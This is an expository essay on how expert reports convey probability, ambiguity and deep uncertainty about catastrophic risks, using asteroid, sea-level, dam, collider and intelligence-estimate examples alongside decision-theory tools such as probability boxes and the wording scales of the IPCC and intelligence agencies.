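# Communicating deep uncertainty about catastrophic risks in expert reports

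## Probability, ambiguity and confidence in expert reports

An expert assessment is a report in which a group of experts judges the state of knowledge on a question for people who have to make decisions. Governments commission such assessments on floods, pandemics, climate change and, more recently, advanced AI. Many of them deal with rare and severe outcomes. Experts can calculate and defend a probability for some of these outcomes, but for others they can describe how the outcome would come about without having an agreed way to work out how probable it is. A report has to convey both kinds of knowledge to readers who took no part in the work.

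Two published statements show the difference. NASA researchers estimated a 1 in 2,700 chance that Bennu, an asteroid about 500 metres wide, will hit the Earth on 24 September 2182, and a 1 in 1,750 chance that it will hit at any time up to 2300. They combined tracking data from a spacecraft that had spent more than two years close to Bennu with a model of the forces on the asteroid, including the faint thrust it gets from giving off the Sun's heat. In 2021 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate science, wrote that a global sea-level rise approaching 2 metres by 2100 under very high emissions "cannot be ruled out due to deep uncertainty in ice sheet processes".

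A reader can compare the Bennu figure with other hazards or set it against the cost of a defence. The sea-level sentence cannot be used this way because it contains no probability. "Cannot be ruled out" applies equally to an outcome with a chance of 1 in 5 and one with a chance of 1 in 5 million, so readers have to guess the probability themselves. RealClimate (2021), a website on climate science, quoted the sentence as a new high-end risk scenario, next to the news that the projections for 2100 had gone up again. The Met Office, in *Past and future sea level rise*, explained that scientists cannot currently quantify the likelihood of rises above the projected range, and then introduced the IPCC's account of them as a "low-likelihood, high impact" storyline. Someone who remembers only that label will think the chance is close to zero.

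Experts who can't give a probability can sometimes still say more than that they "cannot rule out" an outcome. The Independent quoted Robert Kopp, a climate scientist who worked on the assessment, as saying that the odds of crossing poorly understood thresholds grow the further people push the climate from its past state. This implies that a high-emissions future is more dangerous than a low-emissions one, without estimating how dangerous either is.

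### Likelihood, confidence and ambiguity

A probability distribution for a quantity such as sea level in 2100 shows how likely each possible value is, with most of the probability lying within the expected range. Tail risk is the chance of an outcome far more severe than that range. In "heavy-tailed" distributions, probability falls so slowly toward the extremes that a few extreme cases dominate the average. *The use of decision making under deep uncertainty in the IPCC* (2024), a review written mostly by former IPCC authors, points out that with such distributions the best policy may depend on very small errors in the probability of the extremes. These are also the probabilities for which experts have the fewest observations.

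A likelihood is a stated probability, in words or numbers, that an outcome occurs. Confidence is a judgement of how well the evidence and the agreement among experts support a finding. The two can vary separately. NASA's figure for Bennu is a low likelihood based on very good evidence, while an economist's hunch that a recession is 80 per cent probable is a high likelihood that may have very little evidence behind it. Official bodies use a fixed scale of wording for each, and readers easily confuse the two scales. If a finding is likely, its opposite is by definition unlikely, but the same 2024 review explains that low confidence in a finding does not imply high confidence in its opposite. A low-confidence finding is still the best statement that current knowledge allows, so a report can express low confidence in rapid ice loss without implying that it is improbable.

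Ambiguity, in the technical sense, is the lack of a single defensible probability for a stated outcome. It differs from vague wording, since "a rise of 2 metres by 2100" is clear but its probability is ambiguous. *Communicating future sea-level rise uncertainty and ambiguity to assessment users* (Kopp, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 2023) traces ambiguity to cases where several probability distributions are reasonable and analysts cannot agree on how to weight them, or do not trust the weights they have. Ambiguity falls and confidence rises as information becomes more plentiful, reliable and unanimous.

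Deep uncertainty, a related term from decision research, works more like a threshold. *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty*, from RAND, the American research institute where much of this work began, applies the term where experts or stakeholders do not know, or cannot agree on, the right model of a system, the probabilities to put into it, or the value of the possible outcomes. Disagreement about value concerns what people want, so only the conditions about models and probabilities determine whether a report can give a likelihood. According to i2Insights' *Managing deep uncertainty*, analysts in this position can list plausible futures but cannot rank them by likelihood.

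How much uncertainty counts as deep also depends on the decision. The 2024 review gives the example of scientists who place the probability of an extreme rainfall event somewhere between 0 and 5 per cent. That range is usable for many purposes, but flood managers who would act quite differently at 1 per cent than at 5 per cent would still not know what to do.

### Chance, lack of knowledge and Knight's distinction

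Uncertainty has two sources, which reports often fail to distinguish. One is chance variation. A person who knows everything about a fair die still cannot predict the next throw. The other is lack of knowledge about something that is already settled, or that better data would settle.

The uncertainty about whether asteroid 2024 YR4 would hit the Earth or the Moon came almost entirely from missing knowledge. At one stage NASA, in *Latest Calculations Conclude Asteroid 2024 YR4 Now Poses No Significant Threat* (2025), gave it a 2.3 per cent chance of hitting the Earth on 22 December 2032, and added that the figure would become better known with more observations. Later tracking removed the threat to the Earth but left a 4.3 per cent chance of a collision with the Moon on the same date. After the James Webb Space Telescope observed the asteroid twice in February 2026, NASA (2026) ruled out that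 collision too, and expected the asteroid to miss the Moon by 21,200 kilometres. The orbit had not shifted, so the earlier 4.3 per cent reflected only astronomers' incomplete knowledge of it.

It was still a sound probability. Astronomers agree on the laws of motion and know roughly how large their measurement errors are, so they have an accepted method for expressing their uncertainty as a probability. Bennu's 1 in 2,700 is largely the same kind of figure. Experts can lack knowledge and still state a defensible probability, but this becomes difficult when they have no agreed model for calculating one, as with the ice sheets.

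The economist Frank Knight gave the classic statement of this difference in *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* (1921). He proposed keeping the word "risk" for uncertainty that people can measure and "uncertainty" for the kind they cannot. In his account, the difference depends on whether one can form a group of similar cases. A fire insurer cannot say which house will burn but knows from past records what share of houses do. A manufacturer deciding whether to enlarge his factory faces a situation so particular that no table of similar decisions would give him the odds. Knight thought the two kinds shaded into each other, with almost no cases at either extreme. Most expert reports, including the IPCC's, still use "risk" for both kinds.

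Knight also described something close to the modern split between likelihood and confidence. A manufacturer estimates how a venture will turn out, and then estimates how far he can trust that estimate. Knight insisted that these were separate judgements, and that what a person does depends as much on the second as on the first. He illustrated the difference with an urn of red and black balls. One man knows only that the urn holds both colours, while another knows that there are three red balls for every black one. If they have to bet, the first must treat the chances as even and the second can put red at 75 per cent, but only the second man's probability is based on knowledge of the proportions.

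Knight himself gave a reason not to make too much of the distinction between measurable and unmeasurable uncertainty. He wrote that it makes no practical difference to a person facing a single decision in isolation, who has to act on some estimate either way. Decisions about catastrophes seem to be of this type, since nobody can offset a catastrophe against a long run of similar cases. The argument is a good one for a lone bettor who must choose now, but it is weaker for an expert report, which has many readers with different amounts at stake. Most of them can wait, pay for more research, or take a modest step that they can strengthen later, and to choose among those options they need to know whether next year's evidence could overturn the report's estimate. Formal cost-benefit analysis also presupposes a well-defined probability distribution, as Kopp and colleagues note, so a reader who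 uses an ambiguous number in such an analysis gets an answer that looks firmer than it is.

### Three models of one event

A hypothetical case shows why it matters what a report includes. Suppose a city asks a panel of engineers for the yearly probability that the dam above it will fail. The panel has three models. Model A assumes that water is eroding channels through the inside of the dam, which the engineers can neither confirm nor rule out. Model B assumes much slower erosion, and Model C leaves it out and counts only extreme floods. A failure would cost $500 million, and the city could eliminate the danger for $1 million a year.

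| Model | Yearly probability of failure | Chance of a failure within 50 years | Expected loss per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 in 100 | 39.5% | $5,000,000 |
| B | 1 in 1,000 | 4.9% | $500,000 |
| C | 1 in 100,000 | 0.05% | $5,000 |

With equal weight on each model, the average yearly probability is 0.367 per cent, or about 1 in 270. The expected loss is then about 1.8 million dollars a year, and the protection looks worth buying. But no model gives 1 in 270, and Model A accounts for 91 per cent of the figure. If a survey of the dam refuted Model A, the average of the other two would be about 1 in 2,000, roughly a seventh of the original figure. A reader who sees only "1 in 270" cannot know this, or how much depends on the equal weights, which the panel adopted because it had no better option. If the weight on Model A falls below about 16 per cent, with the rest split evenly, the expected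 loss drops below 1 million dollars a year and the protection no longer looks worth buying.

The average yearly chance is also misleading over longer periods. Compounding 1 in 270 over 50 years gives 16.8 per cent, but the correct result under equal weights is 14.8 per cent, the average of the three 50-year chances in the table. This is because whichever model is right will be right in all 50 years, so a mistake about the dam carries over from year to year, unlike chance variation, which starts afresh each year.

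The middle value, 1 in 1,000, is attractive because an actual model produced it and one extreme result cannot shift it much. But it would also stay the same if Model A gave 1 in 10 instead of 1 in 100. At 1 in 1,000, the expected loss is 500,000 dollars, half the cost of the protection, so the city would decline to buy it. Two honest summaries of the same three results therefore lead to opposite decisions, and a city that receives only one of them cannot tell that the other exists.

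The panel might also avoid numbers and call the probability "low". That word fits all three models' estimates, although the highest is a thousand times the lowest. It may also fail to distinguish a small probability from a poorly known one. The IPCC's category of low-likelihood, high-impact outcomes explicitly includes both, covering outcomes whose probability is "low or not well known". Model C alone would justify "low", but for the panel as a whole the probability is "not well known".

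The panel would serve the city better by reporting the whole range, from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 100, and explaining that the models disagree about internal erosion and that the panel has little evidence on whether erosion is under way. A range or set of probabilities like this is called an imprecise probability. It shows the city that its decision depends on erosion and that a survey would be worth paying for, though it does not settle the decision.

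### False precision and omission of the tail

Reports on severe outcomes can make two opposite errors. One is false precision, which means stating a probability more exactly than the evidence supports, as when the panel prints "1 in 270" and nothing else. The other is omission of the tail, which means leaving out a severe outcome, or giving it no weight, because nobody can put a defensible probability on it. A panel that dropped Model A for lack of proof and reported the rest would make this second error.

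The 2024 review of the IPCC's methods collects criticisms that the panel's risk assessments have quantified probabilities where the evidence did not justify it, and that they have focused on average estimates at the expense of the tails. For example, Kopp and colleagues point out that the first three IPCC reports left rapid ice-sheet change out of their tables of projected sea-level rise and treated it as improbable, when it would have been more accurate to call its probability unknown. Pressure to be useful encourages both errors. Advisers who must deliver a single prediction have a reason to sound surer than they are, and the easiest way for a group to agree on a figure is to leave out whatever its members cannot agree on.

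One can detect false precision by checking how far independent models or experts diverge on the same question, and whether the published figure holds when the weights change. The direct test is calibration, the match between stated probabilities and how often the events occur, but this test is slow for rare events. If the dam stood for a hundred years without failing, that record would have had a probability of 99.9 per cent under Model C, 90 per cent under Model B and 37 per cent under Model A. Someone who began with equal weights and updated them by the rules of probability would still give Model A a weight of 16 per cent, and the average would still be about 1 in 500. A long record without failures is therefore weak evidence against the higher estimates of risk. Tests of calibration usually pool many forecasts on different subjects for this reason, in the spirit of Knight's grouping, but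 a good score on everyday events is only indirect support for a figure of 1 in 10,000.

Deciding whether an outcome can be left out of a report calls for different evidence, such as a known process that the models leave out, a precedent in the distant past, a near miss, or an observation that existing models cannot explain. Such evidence can show that an outcome belongs in the report even when it gives almost no information about frequency. An engineer who finds muddy water seeping from the foot of the dam has good reason to present Model A to the city, but cannot tell from the seepage whether Model A's figure of 1 in 100 is right.

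## Formal ways to represent an unknown probability

An engineer who finds muddy water below a dam must decide what to report about the risk of failure. Under Bayesian decision theory, the standard account of rational choice under uncertainty, she should settle on a single probability. In this theory, a probability is a degree of belief rather than a property of the dam, so she can assign one even with little evidence. For each possible action, she then multiplies the value of each outcome by its probability and adds the results to get the action's expected utility. She recommends the action with the highest expected utility.

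The usual defence of this position uses bets. Suppose the engineer charges 30 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if the dam fails this century, and 60 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if it does not. Anyone can buy both for 90 cents and collect $1 whatever happens, so she is certain to lose 10 cents. She can rule out such losses only if her prices obey the rules of probability. But the argument requires her to buy and sell each ticket at the same price. Suppose instead that she will pay at most 10 cents for the first ticket and sell it for no less than 40, and will pay at most 60 cents for the second and sell it for no less than 90. Nobody can then make a sure profit from her, and her prices do not imply a single probability.

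*Climate Change Assessments*, a study by Bradley, Helgeson and Hill of how decision-makers could use the IPCC's findings, quotes the philosopher John Broome in defence of the Bayesian view. Broome accepts that climate policy lacks firm probabilities, but advises people to stick with expected value and "do your best with probabilities and values". Critics answer that a policy-maker may reasonably refuse to base a costly decision on guesses made only because firm probabilities are missing.

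### Ellsberg's urn

One coin has landed heads in about half of 1,000 tosses, and a second coin has never been tossed. A Bayesian who assigns heads a probability of one half for both coins cannot prefer to bet on the tested one. Many people do prefer it, and in 1961 Daniel Ellsberg, then an analyst at RAND, devised a choice problem in which no assignment of probabilities is consistent with such a preference.

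An urn holds 90 balls. Thirty are red, and the other 60 are black or yellow in unknown proportion. A person draws one ball and can win $100 on any of four bets.

| Winning colours | Chance of winning |
|---|---|
| Red | 1/3 |
| Black | between 0 and 2/3 |
| Red or yellow | between 1/3 and 1 |
| Black or yellow | 2/3 |

Most people would rather bet on red than on black, but most would also rather bet on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow". Anyone who prefers red to black because it is likelier to win must think that there are fewer than 30 black balls. Yellow wins in both of the other bets, so preferring "black or yellow" for the same reason means thinking that there are more than 30, and no single probability for black fits both choices.

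Some Bayesians treat the pattern as a mistake that people should correct once they see it, like an error in arithmetic. Others suspect that people distrust whoever filled the urn, in which case people are using information that the puzzle leaves out. The decision theorist Howard Raiffa pointed out that a player can remove the ambiguity by tossing a fair coin to decide whether to bet on black or yellow. The chance of winning is then exactly one third, the same as for red, whatever the urn contains.

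The common choices can also lose a player money. Suppose a cautious player judges each bet by its lowest possible chance of winning, and has paid $1 extra to hold "black or yellow" instead of "red or yellow". The organiser then draws a ball and announces that it is not yellow. Red now has a chance of at least one third, while the chance of black could be zero, so she pays again to switch to red. Both tickets would have won if the ball had been yellow, so she has paid twice to end up with the bet she first turned down. She can avoid this by sticking to her original plan, but then she must ignore her rule after the announcement.

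These replies have some force against the gambler but less against the writer of a report. Raiffa's coin works because the player can bet on either colour, whereas a city below a dam can't choose to gain from the dam's failure. Many readers are averse to ambiguity, rationally or not, and they can't tell from a single number whether the probability is well established or largely unknown. A Bayesian reader loses nothing if the report gives a best estimate along with a range and the reasons for it.

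### Probability boxes

An imprecise probability represents uncertainty about the untested coin or the black balls directly, as a set of probabilities that the evidence permits. Each probability in the set can give a different expected utility for the same action, so the decision-maker needs a further rule to choose between actions. The most discussed rule is maximin expected utility, which selects the action whose lowest expected utility is highest. In the urn example, the lowest expected utilities are one third versus zero for the first choice and two thirds versus one third for the second, so the rule recovers both common choices. Bradley and colleagues call it arguably too cautious, because it considers only the worst member of the set. A less cautious rule takes a weighted average of each action's lowest and highest expected utilities.

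For a quantity such as sea level, analysts can draw the set of distributions as a probability box. A cumulative curve shows, for each level, the chance that the sea stays at or below it. The box consists of an upper and a lower curve that enclose all the defensible curves. Kopp and colleagues use the box's width as a measure of ambiguity. Every distribution in the box puts at least 66 per cent of its probability between the lowest 17th percentile and the highest 83rd, because that range includes the distribution's own 17th and 83rd percentiles. Experts who disagree about the curves can therefore still agree that the range has at least a 66 per cent chance of containing the true level.

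*Constructing Probability Boxes and Dempster-Shafer Structures* (Ferson, Kreinovich and colleagues, 2003), a report for the US Sandia National Laboratories, describes ways to build probability boxes from measurements, models or known limits on a quantity. Even weak knowledge can give a firm bound. For example, if a city knows only that its annual losses average $1 million and are never negative, the chance of losing $100 million or more in a year cannot exceed 1 per cent, because a higher chance would by itself push the average above $1 million.

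A hypothetical port shows how a box can be used in a decision. The port suffers no damage if the sea rises by up to 1 metre by 2100, and the damage increases each time the rise passes one of three levels.

| Rise by 2100 | Chance of staying at or below it | Chance of passing it | Added loss if the sea passes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 metre | 60% to 90% | 10% to 40% | $100 million |
| 1.5 metres | 85% to 99% | 1% to 15% | $300 million |
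| 2 metres | 92% to 99.9% | 0.1% to 8% | $1,600 million |

Multiplying each added loss by its lowest chance gives $10 million, $3 million and $1.6 million, for an expected loss of $14.6 million. The highest chances give $40 million, $45 million and $128 million, for a total of $213 million. The rise above 2 metres accounts for 11 per cent of the lower total and 60 per cent of the upper one, so most of the gap between the totals comes from disagreement about how likely that rise is.

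If a barrier that prevents all of this damage costs $10 million, the port should build it whichever curve in the box is correct. If it costs $250 million, a port that looks only at expected loss should not build it. At $100 million, the answer depends on the decision rule. Maximin favours the barrier, and the weighted rule favours it once the worst case carries more than about 43 per cent of the weight.

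The two totals may also overstate the disagreement. The 40 per cent chance of passing 1 metre may come from one model and the 8 per cent chance of passing 2 metres from another, in which case no single model produces the $213 million total. If the panel still has the separate curves, it should calculate the loss for each and use the box as an outer limit.

### Confidence as nested sets

The IPCC attaches one of five levels of confidence to its probability ranges. The rules above use the range and ignore the confidence. Other decision rules use confidence but require it as a number, and the IPCC only ranks its levels. Bradley and colleagues therefore use a model by co-author Brian Hill that requires only a ranking. It replaces the single set of probabilities with several sets, each contained in the next.

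In their example, a forecaster's best estimate of the chance of rain tomorrow is 40 to 60 per cent. She is more confident in 30 to 70 per cent, and still more confident in 10 to 90 per cent. This follows logically because any probability between 40 and 60 per cent also lies between 30 and 70. She can always gain confidence without new evidence by giving a wider range.

How wide a range of probabilities a decision-maker should consider depends on the stakes. Suppose a stallholder earns $40 if tomorrow is dry and loses $20 if it rains. The best-estimate range is enough for a decision this small. Even at its worst end, a 60 per cent chance of rain, the stallholder can expect to gain $4, and so opens. A festival that would earn $4 million or lose $2 million faces the same odds at 100,000 times the scale. If its organisers require the 10 to 90 per cent range, their worst expected result is a loss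 of $1.4 million, and they cancel. A Bayesian could also cancel, because a $2 million loss would ruin the organisers and so is more than 100,000 times worse than a $20 one. But Hill's model is meant to allow more caution at higher stakes even when outcomes are already measured in utility, whereas expected utility and ordinary maximin then give the same advice at every scale.

The model also resolves an apparent conflict in the IPCC's 2013 findings on climate sensitivity, the eventual warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide. The panel had high confidence that sensitivity was likely (at least 66 per cent probable) to lie between 1.5 and 4.5°C, which leaves up to 34 per cent for all values outside that range, including those above 6°C. It had medium confidence that a value above 6°C was very unlikely (at most 10 per cent probable). With nested sets, both limits can hold, so the chance of exceeding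 6°C is at most 10 per cent with medium confidence and at most 34 per cent with high confidence. A planner with a great deal to lose should use the higher limit.

*The IPCC Uncertainty Framework*, a philosophical comment on the proposal, argues that the panel could not apply it coherently. For most climate variables, nobody has derived the full set of distributions that the evidence as a whole permits. Most published distributions for climate sensitivity rest on only part of the evidence, so none of them represents what anyone should believe overall. Experts ought to combine these distributions instead of just ranking them, because two independent lines of evidence that each make a low value improbable make it even more improbable together, and ranking loses this effect. Even if experts had the full set, they would have no accepted criterion for calling one distribution more plausible than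 another.

Bradley, Helgeson and Hill (2025), in *Navigating confidence–precision trade-offs in assessment*, replied that they had never committed to one procedure for producing confidence judgements, and that the IPCC had already used a version of the disputed procedure in its latest assessment. They blamed excessive Bayesianism for the resistance to trading precision for confidence. Their reply defends the model's structure better than the confidence judgements that go into it. Experts can report a narrow range and a wider one without ranking every possible probability curve, but the comment is right that the model doesn't define where "high confidence" begins, so two panels could set the threshold differently. Hill's model also leaves the decision-maker to choose how much caution the stakes require.

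The nested sets make an old objection to imprecise probability more pressing, because a panel that wants very high confidence can always get it by widening its range until the range is useless. In the port example, a wide range still settled the decision at two of the three prices, but a range of 0 to 100 per cent settles almost nothing. Under maximin, a port that accepted that range would pay up to the full $2 billion to avoid the worst case, and would treat every other danger with the same range alike, although its budget covers only one of them. Evidence cannot narrow such a range either. If the engineers allow any weight on rapid erosion strictly between 0 and 100 per cent, a century without a failure lowers each weight but leaves the range as wide as before. A panel that wants its range to guide decisions therefore has to exclude some probabilities that the evidence does not strictly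 refute, and give its reasons.

### The chance that the argument is flawed

When a probability is very small, the range of estimates may look narrow only because every figure in it depends on the same chain of reasoning. In *Probing the Improbable*, Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008) examined reports that put the chance of a catastrophe at, say, one in a billion, a figure that holds only if the argument behind it is sound.

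Let X be the catastrophe and A the statement that the risk argument is sound. The catastrophe must happen either with A true or with A false, so its probability is the sum of the two cases:

P(X) = P(X and A) + P(X and not-A)

The probability that two things are both true is the probability of one multiplied by the probability of the other given the first. This turns the sum into:

P(X) = P(X|A)P(A) + P(X|not-A)P(not-A)

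The report gives only P(X|A), the chance of catastrophe if the argument is sound. Suppose this is one in a billion, the argument has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and the catastrophe has a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening if the argument is flawed. The possible flaw then adds one in a million to the risk, bringing the total to just over one in a million, about a thousand times the published figure. Refining the calculation further would barely change the total, as the table shows.

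| Calculated risk | Chance of a flaw | Risk if flawed | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in a billion | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | about 1 in a million |
| 1 in a trillion | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | about 1 in a million |
| 1 in a billion | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in a million | about 1 in 900 million |
| 1 in 2,700 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | about 1 in 2,700 |

The correction barely changes NASA's figure for the asteroid Bennu, shown in the last row. It matters only when the calculated risk is far smaller than the chance of a hidden error.

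Allowing a 1 in 1,000 chance of a flaw does not seem pessimistic, given how often scientific work goes wrong. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers if all of them received the scrutiny given to papers in leading journals. The error may lie in the theory, the model or the calculation. Lord Kelvin put the age of the Earth at 20 to 40 million years because nobody yet knew of radioactive heating. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test understood the physics, but their model left out a reaction of lithium-7, and the bomb yielded 15 megatons instead of the predicted 4 to 8. NASA lost the Mars Climate Orbiter because one piece of software used imperial units and another used metric.

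Their test case was particle colliders. Some critics feared that the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider in the United States might create a clump of "strange matter" that would convert the whole Earth. A safety analysis put the chance below 2 in a billion per year of operation, mainly because cosmic rays have long caused similar collisions in space without destroying the stars. The analysis needed about 30 steps. If each step had only a 1 in 10,000 chance of error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3 per cent, more than a million times the calculated annual risk.

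The collider's safety case turned out to contain a flaw. After the machine had run for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom noticed that the Earth's survival is weaker evidence of safety than it looks, since nobody would be alive to observe its destruction. Their corrected analysis put the risk below one in a trillion per year, which upheld the original conclusion and lowered the stated bound. The case shows that a safety argument can be flawed without disaster being likely, though a single case cannot establish what usually happens.

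The formula is weakest here because nobody knows P(X|not-A), the risk given a flawed argument. For the Large Hadron Collider, Ord and colleagues worked backwards from an acceptable level of risk. They counted the destruction of the Earth as at least 6.5 billion deaths and supposed, for illustration, that society would accept 1,000 expected deaths. Even if only 1 in 10,000 such safety arguments were seriously flawed, the risk given a flaw would have to be below 0.15 per cent, and they thought it bold to assume this without a further argument. A physicist could answer that most errors shift a bound by some factor and leave the probability of disaster far below 0.15 per cent. In the third row of the table, where the risk given a flaw is one in a million, the possible flaw adds only a tenth to the published figure. Whether the flaw dominates depends on the probability of a flaw multiplied by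 the risk given a flaw, and the evidence on retractions and slips concerns only the probability of a flaw.

*Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) applies the same reasoning to how courts should treat collider safety, but leaves out the probability of disaster if the safety assessment is wrong. It contrasts a physicist's spoken figure of less than 1 in 10<sup>40</sup> with a 1 in 10 or 1 in 100 chance that the assessment is wrong, and concludes that the chance of error mostly determines the upper limit on the risk. This is correct as an upper limit, but a reader who took it for an estimate would believe there was a 1 to 10 per cent chance of destroying the world, which the formula does not support.

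When the calculated risk is near one in a billion, nearly any error that matters raises the figure, because there is almost no room below it. The best remedy for unknown flaws is to have several independent arguments. A later safety analysis for the Geneva collider argued that tiny black holes would evaporate. If they did not, they should be unable to shed their electric charge, and cosmic rays would then have produced dangerous ones elsewhere. If that argument also failed, white dwarfs and neutron stars would not have survived as long as they have. The danger is real only if all of these arguments are wrong. A report should therefore publish the calculated figure as conditional on its argument, and give the overall risk as a range if the experts can defend one. With a flaw chance of 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100, and a risk given a flaw of 1 in a million to 1 in 100, the one-in-a-billion claim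 becomes a range from about 1 in 900 million to 1 in 10,000.

### Fat tails and breaking points

The economist Martin Weitzman argued in 2009 that the expected loss from some catastrophes may have no finite value. Scientists have limited data for estimating how widely the outcomes of warming could vary, so they must allow for the true spread being larger than their estimate. Averaging over the possible spreads produces a distribution with a "fat tail". Weitzman combined this with the standard assumption that each further loss hurts more as people approach destitution, with no upper limit on the harm. As outcomes get worse, the harm can then grow faster than the probability shrinks.

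Suppose each level of disaster does 20 times as much harm as the one before and is one tenth as likely, starting with a harm of 1 unit at a probability of 10 per cent. The levels add 0.1, 0.2, 0.4 and so on to the expected harm, doubling each time. The total is 3.1 after five levels and 102.3 after ten, and it keeps growing without limit as levels are added. If the probability instead falls by a factor of 10, then 100, then 1,000 and so on, the total settles at about 0.34. It would be hard to distinguish the two cases from observations of mild events.

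Weitzman's point was that any finite answer depends on where the analyst cuts off the harm or the tail, not that society should spend everything on climate policy. He thought this choice may matter more than the discount rates that economists usually argue about. William Nordhaus, who built one of the main economic models of climate change, replied that the result holds only under special assumptions about both the tail and people's preferences. He also objected that it would commit society to spending almost any amount to remove a minute chance of ruin from any source, which no society does. Nordhaus is right about the infinity, which disappears as soon as the worst harm has a limit. But the total still depends heavily on where that limit is set. In the series above, it is 33 times larger if the limit comes at the tenth level instead of the fifth. A report that gives an expected loss for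 such a risk should therefore also state the cutoff it used.

Robust decision making, a method developed at RAND, starts from a proposed plan rather than from probabilities. Analysts test the plan against many possible futures to find the conditions under which it fails, then look for changes that would make it hold up in more of those futures. Finally, they ask how likely the remaining failures would have to be to justify a different choice. *The use of decision making under deep uncertainty in the IPCC* contrasts this family of methods with "predict-then-act" analysis, which requires agreement on a forecast before anyone can make a recommendation. The United States Bureau of Reclamation and seven states used robust decision making to find water strategies that would make the Colorado River Basin less vulnerable, and Costa Rica used it to evaluate its national climate pledge.

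Suppose the port is considering a cheap wall that fails if the sea rises by more than 1.5 metres. For another $20 million, it can build a wall that holds against any rise in the table. Failure would cost at least $400 million, so the stronger wall is worth buying if the chance of passing 1.5 metres is at least 5 per cent, or somewhat lower if the sea might also pass 2 metres. The experts' range of 1 to 15 per cent does not settle the choice. But the port can now ask them whether the chance is above or below about 5 per cent, which is easier to judge than the full shape of the tail. They may agree on this even if they disagree about the rest.

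The method still relies on judgements of probability, because somebody has to decide which futures are plausible enough to test. A plan that must survive every imaginable future will be very expensive or impossible. But if the panel leaves a rise of 2 metres out of the test because it has no probability for it, the port won't find out that its wall breaks at that level.

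## Official wording scales for likelihood and confidence

Expert panels often have to follow official rules when they describe how likely an outcome is, such as a 2-metre rise in sea level. Intelligence agencies, the IPCC and several other official bodies assign each likelihood term a range of probabilities, and some also specify what authors should write when they cannot defend any probability. The rules differ most in how they treat very small and unknown probabilities, which are the ones that matter for catastrophes.

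### Kent's odds table

In March 1951, American intelligence agencies warned in a formal estimate that an attack on Yugoslavia that year was "a serious possibility". A few days later, the head of the State Department's policy planning staff asked Sherman Kent, who had helped produce the estimate, what odds he had in mind. Kent answered about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. The official was startled, because he and his staff had taken the phrase to mean much lower odds. Kent then asked the colleagues who had agreed to the wording, and found that their odds ranged from 20/80 to 80/20.

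Kent (1964), in *Words of Estimative Probability*, told this story to argue for a fixed vocabulary. He and a colleague, Max Foster, had begun with 11 phrases and attached odds to each. They gave this up because their evidence did not justify such fine distinctions and no reader would have noticed them. They started from the numbers instead and settled on five levels, each with a margin. "Probable", for instance, meant 75 per cent, give or take about 12 points.

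Kent kept the word "possible" off this table. He wanted analysts to reserve it for important outcomes that were neither certain nor impossible and whose odds they could not estimate. He also wanted them to use it without modifiers, since phrases such as "serious possibility" and "just possible" imply odds without stating them. A bare "possible" covers as wide a range of probabilities as "cannot be ruled out", but under Kent's rule readers can also infer from it that the analysts could not estimate the odds. He hoped the word would prompt readers to make contingency plans, and warned that it would lose this effect if analysts also used it for trivial matters.

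Kent found that officials seldom accepted "impossible to estimate" as an answer. They asked what the analysts were paid for, or threatened to get a figure from someone who knew less. His office sometimes gave in and supplied figures, but called them "intelligence assumptions for planning" instead of estimates. It once had to produce tables showing how a foreign country might divide a largely imaginary stockpile of nuclear material among weapons that did not yet exist. The staff printed a warning in red across the tables in case somebody separated them from the text.

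According to the CIA's introduction to a later copy of the essay, Kent's efforts to quantify such judgements "did not prevail". The US Defense Intelligence Agency tried percentages in two of its main product lines in January 1976, but the rules American and British analysts follow today are still based on words.

### American and British intelligence rules

American estimates also came to include statements of confidence, often without explanation. The National Intelligence University, a US government college, cites the October 2002 estimate of Iraq's weapons programmes as an example. That estimate and the attacks of 11 September 2001 led Congress to require regular reviews of how well analysts express uncertainty. A 2007 directive required analysts to state their level of confidence and explain the basis for it.

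The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the American agencies, replaced that directive with the current one, Intelligence Community Directive 203. ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015) requires analysts who express a likelihood in words to choose from seven bands, from "almost no chance" (1 to 5 per cent) to "almost certain" (95 to 99 per cent). Confidence is a separate judgement about the sources and reasoning behind the likelihood. Analysts must not put a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence, so "we have moderate confidence that an attack is unlikely" breaks the rule.

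The directive contains no rule for outcomes whose probability nobody can defend. Analysts must explain what causes their uncertainty, such as gaps in knowledge, and should name signs that would change their judgement. ODNI calls it particularly important to consider alternative explanations and futures when an improbable event could have a large impact. But ODNI also tells analysts not to avoid difficult judgements for fear of being wrong, and the directive has no equivalent of Kent's unmodified "possible". An analyst with no defensible odds may therefore feel obliged to choose a probability band.

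According to the UK government, Britain's Defence Intelligence developed a common yardstick in the early 2000s, and agencies across the intelligence community now use an updated form. The version in the government's *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025) has seven bands with gaps between them, so no term covers a probability of 22 per cent. "Realistic possibility", which sounds close to the phrase that misled Kent's readers, now means 40 to just under 50 per cent. Analysts use words because their judgements rarely rest on quantitative data, and numbers would make them look too precise. The defined bands are meant to stop analysts writing sentences such as "if X were to occur then Y might happen", which suggest a judgement without making one.

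British analysts also rate their confidence as high, moderate or low. They base the rating on the information they have, how rigorously they have examined it, and how complex or changeable the subject is. They also state what remains uncertain and, where appropriate, what would raise their confidence.

### The IPCC guidance of 2000, 2005 and 2010

Richard Moss and Stephen Schneider wrote the IPCC's first common guidance in 2000. Its five-point confidence scale defined each level as a range of probabilities, from "very low" (0 to 5 per cent) to "very high" (95 to 100 per cent). The physical-science volume adapted this into a seven-point scale of likelihood.

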